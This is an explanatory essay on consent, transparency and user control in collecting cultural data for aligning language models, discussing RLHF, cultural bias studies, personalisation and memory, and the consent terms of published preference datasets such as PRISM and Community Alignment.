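# Consent, transparency and user control in collecting cultural data for AI alignment

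## What is cultural data, and how is it used to align AI?

Value alignment means making an AI system act in keeping with human values. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large amounts of text and reply in ordinary language. Their users live in many countries and disagree about religion, family, authority and much else, so a developer aligning a model has to decide whose values it should follow. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) treats this as the fundamental issue in the field. It lists several candidates, including a system's direct users, the people its decisions affect, vulnerable groups, policymakers and the population at large.

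Developers can align a model with cultural communities. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines cultural value alignment as a model's ability to respond, across many culturally sensitive situations, in line with the distribution of judgments within a community. The target is a distribution because members of a community disagree with one another. Aligning a model this way requires cultural data, which record a person's or a community's values, norms, practices or language, or the background from which someone guesses these.

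### From one choice to a changed model

Much of the data used to align AI is preference data, meaning people's ratings of AI answers or their choices between them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible reply expresses hope that the user's faith will bring strength, and another says that healing takes time. If a participant prefers the reply about faith, the dataset then holds the user's message, the chosen reply, the rejected reply and often some facts about the participant.

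Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe for turning such records into a change in a model. The developer first trains a language model to follow users' questions. People's comparisons then serve to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a message and a reply and returns a single number, r, as a score. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers the chosen reply depends only on the gap between the two scores:

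P = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty, −log P. If both replies about grief start with the same score, P is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. Once training has made the reply about faith score 2 points higher than the other, P is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. In the last step, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimising procedure makes the language model more likely to write the kind that score highly. As a result of the participant's choice, a grieving person elsewhere gets a reply that draws a little more on faith. A single comparison changes the model very little, which is why the dataset that Zhang and colleagues published contains 233,319 of them.

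A participant's choice between replies gives developers limited information about that person's values. Lambert notes that the chosen reply is often just better than the alternatives shown, and if none of the replies expresses the participant's own view, the data doesn't record it. When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies at a time from current models, 60 to 80% of the sets had no reply that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. The choice also doesn't show why the participant made it. Someone may pick a reply about faith because it is better written, so Yao and colleagues argue that developers should ask people directly about their value priorities. Developers therefore have reason to ask who made each choice and why, and collecting that information turns preference data into cultural data.

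### Four kinds of cultural data

Stated values are what people say when asked about their values, whether in answers to a questionnaire, a principle in their own words, or a value profile (a short text describing what a person values). They are the easiest kind of cultural data to ask permission for because people know what they are disclosing. Their weakness is that they are abstract. Yao and colleagues collected answers to general questionnaires and priorities in concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The questionnaire answers only weakly predicted the concrete priorities, and a person's priorities could reverse from one topic to the next.

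Developers use demographic labels such as nationality, ethnicity, religion, age and gender as stand-ins for culture. EU law gives some of these, including religion and ethnic origin, special protection. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the research, classes all these labels as demographic proxies, as distinct from semantic proxies like food, kinship terms and etiquette. Researchers tend to rely on the crudest proxies. *CultureMINE* (2026), a later survey, reports that 72.8% of the papers it covers use language as their main proxy for culture and 22.2% use a country or region. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, object that relying on such proxies turns culture into static stereotypes.

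They have a point, but the obvious remedy, describing each person's culture more carefully, reduces privacy because it requires more personal information. To establish that a participant really belonged to a community, Yao and colleagues looked at nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, primary language, family background and how the person described her own identity.

Behaviour in conversations is what people reveal unintentionally while asking for something else. A request for help with a wedding speech, or for advice about an ageing parent, can reveal the user's religion or sense of family duty. Anything a system guesses about a user in this way is an inferred attribute. *AI and My Values* (2026) studied how well people think an AI system can extract their values from casual chat. Its participants signed a consent form beforehand, so they at least knew that their conversations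 would be studied.

Community materials are recordings, stories, songs and similar records of a shared way of life. Yao and colleagues sort existing alignment data into collections of differing viewpoints, synthetic profiles, social surveys, and conversations with feedback, and a recorded story has no obvious place in any of these types. One person may have told the story, but many others have a claim to it. Its meaning also depends on context, which Orlowski and colleagues illustrate with the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's example of a twitch and a wink. Both are the same movement of the eyelid, and only context makes the wink a message. A developer who takes a story without knowing who may tell it, and when, similarly misses its meaning.

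### How developers obtain it

The most deliberate way to collect cultural data is to pay participants. Zhang and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for their survey. Commercial developers more often buy comparisons from specialist vendors. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks. Paid participants know that they are producing data, but it is less clear whether the data express their own values, because vendors' workers follow detailed instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether these workers report their own preferences or the client's.

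Users of deployed products supply data without pay when they press a thumbs-up button, choose between two answers side by side, or simply chat. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some keep them indefinitely. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, distinguish annotators, who label data as a job, from data subjects, whose writing on the web was used for training without their consent and often without their knowledge. Chat users fall between the two, because they know they are using a product but may not know they are also supplying data to its maker.

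Developers and researchers also reuse social surveys, especially the World Values Survey, which has asked large representative samples about religion, family and politics for decades. No other source has comparable coverage, but Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) argue in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* that such surveys are imperfect proxies because they cannot show how people apply their values when they use a particular AI system. An interviewer in 1999 also could not have asked respondents for consent to use their answers in AI alignment, because nobody foresaw that use. The harm to any one respondent is probably small, since researchers mostly compare models with national distributions of answers.

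The same difficulty is greater with community archives. A developer who licenses or copies an archive deals with its custodian, while the people on the recordings may be dead or may have spoken to a researcher for a very different purpose.

The remaining method needs no one's permission. A developer can instruct a model to answer as a person of a given culture, age and religion, and then train on the answers. These synthetic personas are cheap and expose no one's private information. But the answers are simulated, and Yao and colleagues found that simulated members of a community were less varied than real ones and over-represented particular subgroups. *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) argues that replacing human participants with models conflicts in principle with the aims of representation and inclusion. This objection seems right, because the method gives no one a say in the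 data.

### Why developers want it

The best-known evidence that AI alignment needs cultural data comes from *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), which was later extended to models released up to May 2024. The researchers put ten questions from international values surveys to five of OpenAI's GPT models and mapped the answers alongside survey results for 107 countries and territories. One axis of the map runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance and gender equality. All five models landed near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o, for instance, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

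Tao and colleagues then tried a simple fix they call cultural prompting, in which they told the model to answer as a person born and living in a given country. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, and its average distance across all countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and the instruction brought GPT-4o closer to only 71% of the countries and territories.

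Newer models behave differently. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash against survey results for 40 countries on the same pair of axes. Their units differ from those of Tao and colleagues, so the numbers are not directly comparable. When the question named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position, a large error given that the typical country lies 0.40 from the centre of the map. When the question named the country, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24. The answers were still out of date, resembling survey results from about four and a half to seven years before the latest survey, and four of the five worst errors concerned places in East and Southeast Asia.

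Current models can reproduce much about national cultures when asked, but they mainly lack recent information and knowledge of who is asking. A country label tells them only part of who the user is. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, told GPT-5.4 which country its user came from, and its answers moved towards that country's survey results by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they asked it to predict how a person from that country would answer, the shift was 0.073. The smaller shift may not be a fault, since a user in Cairo who asks for advice has not asked for the average Egyptian's opinion. Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within each of their five countries, and that the English answers of the 21 models they tested matched only 41% of people's preferences. Findings like these lead developers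 beyond national averages and towards data about individuals, where consent matters most.

### Training a model for everyone, adapting answers to one person

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is fasting for Ramadan and asks for dinner ideas. The chatbot may store a note and, a week later, suggest meals for after sunset. This is cultural personalisation, which means changing a model's answers to suit a user's known or guessed culture. The developer may also add the conversation to the data for its next model. Agreeing to this use is quite different from agreeing to personalisation, even though both draw on the same message.

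With the stored note, she gets the benefit and runs the risk herself, and the note stays in one place where she could in principle read or erase it. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) presents a method for fitting answers to a person's values and warns of one such risk, that the same method could be used for persuasion. It calls informed, revocable consent a precondition for responsible use, whether a profile comes from a questionnaire or is inferred.

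Training spreads both benefit and risk. Her sentence slightly affects the answers everyone receives, and she can no longer inspect it. Agreeing to training is more like taking part in research than changing a setting, and consent to the stored note does not imply consent to training. The value-profile study is an example of limited consent. Its profiles came from an earlier project whose consent terms did not allow publication, so the researchers released their test scenarios, prompts and code but not the raw profiles.

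### Three requirements and how to test for them

Data collection is voluntary when a person can refuse and lose only what the data would have made possible. An opt-in rule allows collection only after she agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until she objects. Opting out therefore protects only people who know about the collection. King and colleagues describe an opt-out practice, in which chats are used for training by default.

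Data collection is transparent when people can learn, before deciding whether to consent, what the developer collects, what it infers about them, how it will use that information and how long it will keep it. King and colleagues report that privacy policies often leave out essential information. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) tested a better approach than a policy, using a research tool that requested a limited stretch of browsing history only when it was relevant to a particular AI conversation and its outcome. Participants were more willing to share once they understood the purpose and scope. They had already volunteered for a study, so the general public may be warier.

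Users control collection when they can see what a system holds about them, correct it, delete it and stop further use. Ziems and colleagues count personal memory stores among the features that give users some agency. However, stored notes are only part of the user model, since an assistant can also make guesses about someone during a conversation without storing them.

A reader can try these tests on any chatbot:

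| Requirement | Where data trains a model for everyone | Where data adapts answers to one user |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | On a new account, is training on chats off until the user turns it on? Does the product work as well if it stays off? | Can the user refuse personalisation and still get full, ordinary answers? |
| Transparent | Do the sign-up screens alone make clear that chats will train models, and how long the developer keeps them? | Can the user find out what the assistant holds about her background, and which parts it guessed? |
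| Controllable | Can the user stop further use? Does the developer explain what happens to data it has already used? | If the user corrects or deletes one fact, do later answers change to match? |

A product can pass the tests in one column and fail those in the other. The tests also assume that the data describe one person who can answer for herself, which is rarely true of community materials.

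The bargain behind these requirements predates the chatbots. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, first issued in 2014, Hibbard (2015) argued that no written set of rules could capture human values and that a future AI would have to learn them statistically. It would observe everybody, build a model of each person, and ask each modelled person to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. It would then choose actions to raise the average rating, giving extra weight to the least satisfied. Hibbard acknowledged that this was very intrusive. He proposed openness about the system's design and purpose, along with a contract in which people would agree to let the AI model them and it would take their values into account when choosing its actions.

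Hibbard also considered people who refuse, and his terms seem less fair to them. He describes two levels of opting out. At the milder level, a person declines to talk to the system, but it continues to observe and model her. Her values still count, though perhaps less accurately. That would fail the test of voluntariness, because refusing to talk does not stop the surveillance. At the stronger level, the system does not model her and observes her only by accident, such as when she speaks to somebody under observation. She then has no direct influence on what the system does, and her only protection, Hibbard writes, is the compassion of other people. Preference data works in a similar way on a smaller scale, since a reward model learns from the people who took part, and the result also affects those who did not.

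## Why should giving cultural data be voluntary, open and under the person's control?

Hibbard's contract assumes that an AI system needs people's agreement before it models them. Writers who share that assumption give different reasons for it, which support different rules. Some worry about what others could do with a record of someone's religion or ethnicity. Some hold that people have a right to describe themselves. Others doubt that a developer may speak for people who never agreed to it, and some hope that trust will produce better data.

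Researchers worked out most of these reasons in neighbouring fields. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, studied companies that collect demographic data to check whether software for hiring and similar decisions treats groups equally. They describe three risks to individuals: loss of privacy, assignment to a wrong category, and use of the data for something the person never agreed to. They also warn that collection can harm communities by expanding surveillance, spreading a false picture of what belonging to a group means, and leaving private companies to decide what counts as unfair treatment. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, considered language models that learn from each user's own feedback, which ChatGPT did not yet offer. Later work has extended both papers.

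### Protection from misuse

A record that someone is Muslim or Kurdish can expose her to discrimination, and in some places to violence. The company that collects it can't promise that nobody will later steal it, buy it or demand it by law. Since she would suffer most of the harm, she should decide whether to run the risk. She can't decide sensibly without knowing who will hold the record and what they will use it for.

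Andrus and Villeneuve cite a case in which US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports migrants, bought mobile phone location data and used it to model the movements of undocumented immigrants. Data about some members of a group can thus help an agency watch many others. Even without a list of undocumented people, an agency can use country of birth, spoken language and contact lists to help guess who they are. Yao and colleagues recorded some very similar details to establish that their participants belonged to a community. The ICE case involved location data, so it doesn't show how likely such misuse is for an alignment dataset, but it does show that commercial data can reach an agency with power over the people it describes. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) points to long histories of demographic data being misused against vulnerable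 communities, and concludes that handling the data responsibly matters as much as the method of measurement.

Consent protects people against misuse of their data less than the argument for it suggests. It does not prevent theft, and a purpose that was stated honestly can go out of date. In 2019 the US government built the PATTERN tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and to guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was ordered to use it also in deciding which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. The danger of misuse is therefore at least as good a reason for limiting how data may be used and deleting records early as for asking permission.

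One person's agreement to share data can also expose other people. Andrus and Villeneuve borrow the term "privacy dependencies" for this. Once a system has learned how members of a group behave, it can infer that someone belongs to the group even if she disclosed nothing, so refusing doesn't protect her if enough people like her have agreed.

The argument also cannot justify collecting no data. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many American states and localities left race out of their case records, and Andrus and Villeneuve note that this hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. A developer with no data about a group may similarly fail to notice that its model serves that group badly.

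### The right to say who one is

Suppose a system wrongly infers from a user's surname that she is Hindu. The error may do her no material harm, but the system has assigned her an identity when she could have stated her own. According to the argument from self-identification, this is wrong in itself, because people have a special authority over who they are.

Andrus and Villeneuve distinguish three ways to obtain a label. The person can choose it, someone else can assign it from a photograph or text, or a statistical model can infer it. Self-identification probably gives the most accurate labels, but people often decline to answer, which leaves many gaps. Inference fills the gaps easily but with more errors. One common American method infers race from surname and postcode. It can only return one of six census categories, so it cannot separate, for example, Pacific Islanders from Asian Americans.

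Self-identification matters more in value alignment than in the setting these researchers had in mind. An investigator studying whether landlords discriminate needs to know how landlords perceive an applicant, and the applicant's own description may even mislead. A developer who wants to know what a person values has no such reason to prefer a stranger's impression to that person's own description.

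Kirk and colleagues list "essentialism and profiling" among the risks of personalised models, meaning that a system sorts people into categories without their consent, based on simple assumptions. In one study they cite, researchers used a language model to draw up value profiles from speech. A speaker who said "I miss my mum" counted as valuing benevolence, while one who spoke of forcing a daughter to sleep in her own bed counted as valuing power and conformity. In a revised version of the paper, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues add that profiling is more likely when a system learns a user's traits implicitly than when it asks for them.

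Categories can also change the people placed in them. Andrus and Villeneuve refer to the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect", in which people start to see their own actions through the category others have given them and adjust their behaviour to fit. They consider this a minor risk when a company only tests for unequal treatment, and a greater one when a platform tailors what people see. Cultural personalisation also tailors what people see. For example, an assistant that treats a user as devout may give them answers suited to devout people for years.

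People routinely guess at each other's backgrounds, which weakens the argument against inferring them. A waiter who addresses a customer in Spanish is making such a guess, and few people would call it a violation. She can correct him on the spot, but she can't correct a label in a hidden profile. The argument therefore supports a right to see and correct inferences more clearly than it supports a ban on making them. It also gives little support to the usual checkbox form, because the developer has already decided which identities to list.

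In *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, published by the non-profit Partnership on AI, McCullough and Villeneuve (2025) place collection methods on a scale from inference, which gives people no say, to surveys in which people describe themselves in their own words. They urge organisations to move towards such surveys and to keep checking that the labels still fit. They also concede that inference can carry fewer privacy risks and include people no survey would reach, so self-description and privacy can conflict.

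### Speaking for people who never agreed

A developer who says that a model reflects Brazilian values, or its users' values, claims to speak for many people. Someone who speaks for others ordinarily needs their permission, or at least has to let them object. If the developer worked out those values from scraped text or inferred profiles, the people represented have not given permission and may not know that anyone is representing them.

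Kirk and colleagues give reason to think the problem is real, although they object to the small number of workers involved, not to a lack of consent. They describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which the preferences of a few paid workers, mostly in the United States, shape a model for everyone. For one OpenAI system, five contractors supplied half the data, and for an Anthropic dataset about 20 workers supplied 80%. Those workers had chosen to take the job, but their consent did not help the millions of users who then received answers fitted to the workers' tastes. A developer can have the participants' consent without having a mandate from the people they stand for.

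Andrus and Villeneuve add that whoever holds the data also frames the question. They give the example of insurers, who made it seem normal for each person to pay for her own statistical risk, and used this to defend charging some demographic groups more. In value alignment, the developer similarly decides which values to ask about and which answers to offer, so a participant may consent to every question without having had any say in what was asked.

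Later guidance aims to share that power. McCullough and Villeneuve advise organisations to agree with the people concerned on what fairness means, and they describe involvement ranging from a questionnaire to a real share in decisions. They warn that companies can stage such exercises to create the appearance of approval. Their central idea is data justice, a right to choose whether, how and for what purpose one appears in a dataset. According to Partnership on AI's *Creating Equitable AI Systems with the Participatory & Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines*, public comments led the organisation to make this a collective right as well as an individual one. The guidelines also include a risk missing from the 2022 list, the extraction of knowledge from Indigenous and other historically dispossessed communities.

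Taken strictly, the argument would also require pollsters to ask every citizen before describing a nation, which nobody thinks they need to do. A model goes further than a poll because its answers to a person depend on what people like her are supposed to want. But even a government can represent citizens without each one's consent, as long as it follows a fair procedure and people can contest the result. By that standard, legitimacy requires openness about whose values went into a model and a way for people to object. It doesn't obviously require opt-in consent from each person, and a strict opt-in rule could make a model less representative if certain groups tended to refuse.

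### Does trust produce better data?

The practical argument is that people tell the truth to data collectors they trust, and that voluntary, open collection earns trust. If so, developers should want these requirements out of self-interest.

There is little evidence on how consent affects the data people give. Andrus and Villeneuve report that far fewer users of Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, shared their HIV status on the app after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. This shows that a breach of trust can lead people to stop sharing data. Nobody measured whether the remaining answers were more honest, so the episode doesn't show that asking permission improves honesty.

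Asking people directly for sensitive details may also reduce participation. Andrus and Villeneuve observe that such requests make people think about their privacy and wonder what the company will do with the answers, which is one reason companies avoid asking. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, explaining the purpose made people more willing to share, but only among volunteers.

People's trust in a developer is also poor evidence that the developer deserves it. Kirk and colleagues cite a study in which personalisation made consumers more willing to disclose personal information to a digital assistant, whether or not the assistant was any safer. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports cross-country experiments on chatbots, one with 1,100 people in ten countries, and finds that design choices that raised trust in some populations could lower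 it in others. A developer could therefore win trust by giving its chatbot a friendly manner suited to each market, without changing how it handles data.

The argument from data quality also has a deeper weakness, because it would support secret collection if that turned out to give more accurate data. It can give a developer an extra motive to ask people for permission, but the moral case has to rest on the other arguments.

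### What personalisation adds

When a model adapts to one person, the data can benefit her directly, which changes the balance of reasons. Kirk and colleagues set out eight benefits and eleven risks in 2023:

| | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| For the user | Efficiency; usefulness; autonomy; empathy and companionship | Effort of giving feedback; addiction and over-reliance; reinforced habits and biases; profiling; treating the model as human; loss of privacy |
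| For society | Inclusion and accessibility; diversity and representation; wider participation; productivity | Unequal access; polarisation; malicious use; lost jobs; environmental harm |

Many of the benefits of personalisation come with a related risk. A model that understands a user better is more useful to her, and for the same reason she may come to depend on it. Of these benefits and risks, those involving autonomy bear most on consent. Kirk and colleagues argue that personalisation can give users more control over a technology, but only with sufficient protections on how companies collect their data, because people act autonomously only when nobody is pressuring them. Andrus and Villeneuve write that ordinary practice falls short of this, because many people hand over data they would rather keep when they see no reasonable way to live without the service.

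Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers of rules. In the first, the company that provides the model must block responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content. In the second, that company or the maker of an application built on the model can add its own limits and requirements, such as having the model present several viewpoints on contentious topics. In the third, users choose the responses they want within the companies' limits. A lower tier can never override a higher one, so if the provider forbids advice on making bombs, no user setting can allow it.

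This framework has tiers for what a model may produce but none for what a company may collect. A company could let a user make her assistant as sarcastic as she liked and still record her religion without asking. The 2024 version narrows this gap a little. It recasts the tiers as legal bounds, organisational bounds and a zone that belongs to the user, and it suggests that users could be free to set what the model remembers. It also lists respect for a user's values as a separate benefit, with the example of an earlier OpenAI system that gave mostly Western and American details when asked what a wedding looks like.

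Since then, researchers have shifted their attention from the model's answers to the stored information behind them. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) points out that an assistant's memory of past conversations can make it drift towards a user's opinions, even if nobody designed it to. The paper recommends a setting for how far the assistant adapts, along with a version that does not personalise at all. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) warns that a system could infer political preferences a person never disclosed and reuse them for personalisation without her consent. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026), which presents a long-term memory method for AI agents, calls for explicit consent before a system stores personal information. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) repeats a worry from the 2023 list that sophisticated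 personalisation may mainly benefit people who are good with technology, which is likely true of sophisticated privacy settings too.

### Is control itself a cultural value?

These arguments assume that people want control over their cultural data. If people in some cultures want it more than people in others, a rule meant to protect cultural diversity could impose one culture's ideal on everyone.

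*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence. It draws on a distinction in cultural psychology between two models of the self. In the independent model, people see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings. In the interdependent model, they see themselves as connected to other people and their environment, and they adjust to both. In a pilot study, 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese respondents rated whether a person should ideally influence the environment or be influenced by it. On a scale where 7 meant that the person strongly influences the environment, the averages were 4.47, 4.20 and 3.62, respectively.

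The main study analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six imagined systems, such as an AI that manages a home, supports learning or monitors endangered species. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it is for people to control what the AI does and how important it is to feel a connection with it.

| Average rating | European American | African American | Chinese |
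|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |

European American and Chinese respondents' ratings of control differed by 0.49 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.77). That is about half a standard deviation, so the two groups overlap heavily. Group membership accounted for 5% of the variation in ratings of control (η² = .05), compared with 17% for ratings of connection. When Ge and colleagues adjusted for gender, age, income and familiarity with AI, the gap in control shrank slightly, to 0.44.

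The difference is therefore probably real in these samples, but it can't support a broad claim about East and West. The Chinese respondents were younger and more often male than the others, and a third of those who started failed the attention checks. Ge and colleagues did not adjust for education. This matters because *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) cites research in which gender, age and education were strongly associated with attitudes to AI, while national culture played a secondary role. It also notes that direct cross-cultural studies of what people want from AI remain scarce. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland twice and found that public opinion on AI had shifted by the second survey. It also argues that results from one country do not simply carry over to others.

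The study's single question about control was also about what an AI does, not about consent or who should hold a respondent's personal data. Someone may be happy for a household AI to take the initiative but still object strongly to its maker recording her religion. The Chinese average of 3.72 is well above the middle of the scale, and Ge and colleagues interpret it as a desire for control, though a weaker one.

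Still, they have a point about emphasis. They argue that the focus on human control of AI, which is common in American technology, comes from the independent model of the self. If so, a developer who thinks a page of settings is enough is following an idea of respect particular to some cultures. People who think of their relation to AI as a connection may care more about whether the developer behaves loyally than about how many settings it provides. This objection weakens the argument from misuse least, because a leaked record can harm people whatever they think about autonomy.

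### An option nobody has to use

Defenders of control can reply that offering privacy settings doesn't oblige anyone to use them, while leaving them out gives users who care no way to control their data. The two groups' ratings also overlap, so many Chinese respondents must have rated control higher than many European Americans did. A developer who offered fewer controls in China because of the averages would be classifying individuals by nationality, which is wrong according to the argument from self-identification.

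The reply is effective against the charge that control is an imposition, but it doesn't cover people who never change the settings and so get whatever the default is. For sensitive records there is good reason to prefer opt-in, because a user who would have agreed can still do so later, while nobody can take back a leaked record of her religion.

Giving users an option can also make little difference to what a company stores. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their data to research. Users could review and delete these memories, but only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. The saved memories of 54% of participants contained special category data, such as facts about their health, even though OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information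 unless asked. The figures are approximate, because the researchers found requests by searching for words like "remember" and used a language model to label the sensitive entries. Some users were no doubt content with what ChatGPT had saved, but being able to delete memories gave them little say in which ones it created.

*What should AI forget?* (2026) concludes that requiring users to foresee risks and configure their own protection places too much responsibility on them. It proposes that an assistant leave potentially sensitive information out of its memory unless there is a clear reason to store it. This default would also suit people who don't want to manage their data, so it addresses the cultural objection better than more settings would.

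The reply is least convincing when data belong to several people. If a family or an Indigenous nation holds that no single member may release a shared story, then giving each member the option to release it is not neutral, because any member who releases it decides for all the others.

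## How do published alignment datasets ask for consent?

Researchers who publish alignment data usually recruit willing, paid participants, so consent should work best in their projects. They can use a consent form to tell participants who will hold their answers, what the answers are for and how to withdraw them. Some teams publish these terms, while others describe their participants in detail but don't report what those participants agreed to.

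Much of this work follows PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues published in 2024. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and links each choice between AI replies to the person who made it. In HH, an older dataset from Anthropic, 115 annotators made 169,352 comparisons, but according to Zhang and colleagues the published data do not separate one annotator's choices from another's. Developers can learn only general preferences from such data. With PRISM they can check whether older people, or people in one country, prefer different answers, which cultural alignment requires. But linking choices to individuals also creates a small profile of each participant.

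Several later collections keep individual records in the same way. Meta's Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) is the largest by number of comparisons. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, for which people chatted with two unnamed models at once and judged which was better. Re3Culture (Yao and colleagues) records which values people rank highest when they answer a difficult question. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked Malaysians whether AI replies on local topics were acceptable. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge AI-generated images of their own country's food, clothing and buildings. It tests image generators rather than chatbots, but it includes the consent form, so readers can check what participants saw.

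| Collection | Who took part | Background recorded | What the data contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Age, gender and ethnicity, among others | 27,172 comparisons, with written feedback on conversations |
| Community Alignment, by Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 annotators in five countries, hired through a data-labelling platform | Country, age, gender, ethnicity | 233,319 comparisons, 44% with written reasons |
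| HUMAINE, by Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 people in the US and UK, hired through Prolific | Country, age, ethnicity, political affiliation | 119,890 judgments, plus labels describing each conversation |
| Re3Culture, by Yao and colleagues | Over 700 people from four Asian cultures, screened for ties to the culture | Nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family, cultural identity, age, gender, region | Each person's value questionnaires, ranked values and written answers |
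| Hidden Consensus, by Chua and colleagues | 20 people in Malaysia, from 53 who registered online | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, language, work, home state | 963 ratings, each with a written reason |
| CuRe, by Rege and colleagues | Workers from 64 countries, hired through Prolific | Residence, nationality, first language, birthplace, age, sex | Ratings and comments from 2,700 surveys |

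### Recruitment and pay

Two separate groups took part in Meta's project. The 15,000 people YouGov recruited only answered a survey, each choosing between ready-made replies to 20 prompts. The 233,319 comparisons came from the 3,603 annotators, who also wrote every prompt after the opening turn of a conversation. A survey respondent's agreement to contribute to a finding about public opinion would not cover the annotators' work, which produced training data partly in their own words.

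Employees of Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for research, wrote HUMAINE. In an unusual arrangement, the company that found and paid the participants therefore also published data about them, including their ethnicity and politics. Participants picked their own topics, and 12.9% of the conversations were about health or medicine. While they typed, an AI model checked their messages for low effort, and people who received three warnings had to leave the study. Another model later labelled every transcript by subject, difficulty and how satisfied the user seemed.

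The HUMAINE paper gives no consent wording or withdrawal terms, so readers can't tell whether participants knew about this second analysis or were asked to consent to it. The main texts of the Community Alignment and Re3Culture papers don't set out consent terms either, though both papers leave much of the detail about participants to appendices. All three papers explain at length how they balanced their samples, but a developer deciding whether to train on the data needs to know what participants agreed to just as much as their ages.

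Pay varied widely. Meta's annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. HUMAINE paid £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, or about £2.25 a session. Chua and colleagues tied pay to the Malaysian minimum wage. Higher pay is fairer to workers, but it doesn't make their consent freer, because it can also persuade people to accept terms they dislike. Being able to stop without losing money already earned matters more for consent, and Chua and colleagues told their participants that they could do this.

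### Two sets of terms compared

The Malaysian study and CuRe provide enough detail to compare what participants were promised.

| | Hidden Consensus | CuRe |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Research and any publication that results | Analysing how generative AI misrepresents participants' cultures |
| Skipping questions | Allowed for any prompt, with advance warning of sensitive topics | Not mentioned in the form |
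| Pay | Minimum wage, kept for finished work after withdrawal | Not mentioned in the form |
| Publication | Anonymised findings, with registration details kept apart | Anonymised data shared with other researchers |
| Withdrawal | At any time, with no terms for answers already given | At any time, with deletion from the researchers' server |

Chua and colleagues set better consent terms for people while they were taking part. They warned participants beforehand that some prompts dealt with race relations, religion, language policy and regional identity, and let them skip any prompt that made them uncomfortable.

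That freedom can shrink the dataset. The study gave each prompt to three people and dropped any prompt without three complete responses, so a single refusal could remove a question from the results. The most sensitive prompts were presumably the most likely to be dropped. Of 371 initial prompts, 107 passed all the checks, but the paper doesn't separate prompts lost to missing answers from those the researchers removed as incoherent. A larger study could avoid the problem by assigning a few spare participants to each prompt.

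The study's main finding is that, for 79% of the prompts, two or more replies each had the approval of at least two of the three participants. A developer that trains a model only on the most popular reply discards the others. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A participant from Sabah might gladly give her judgment so that a model represents people like her, and then find that the training method discarded her answer. An honest explanation of why the data is being collected would therefore include how a developer will combine the answers.

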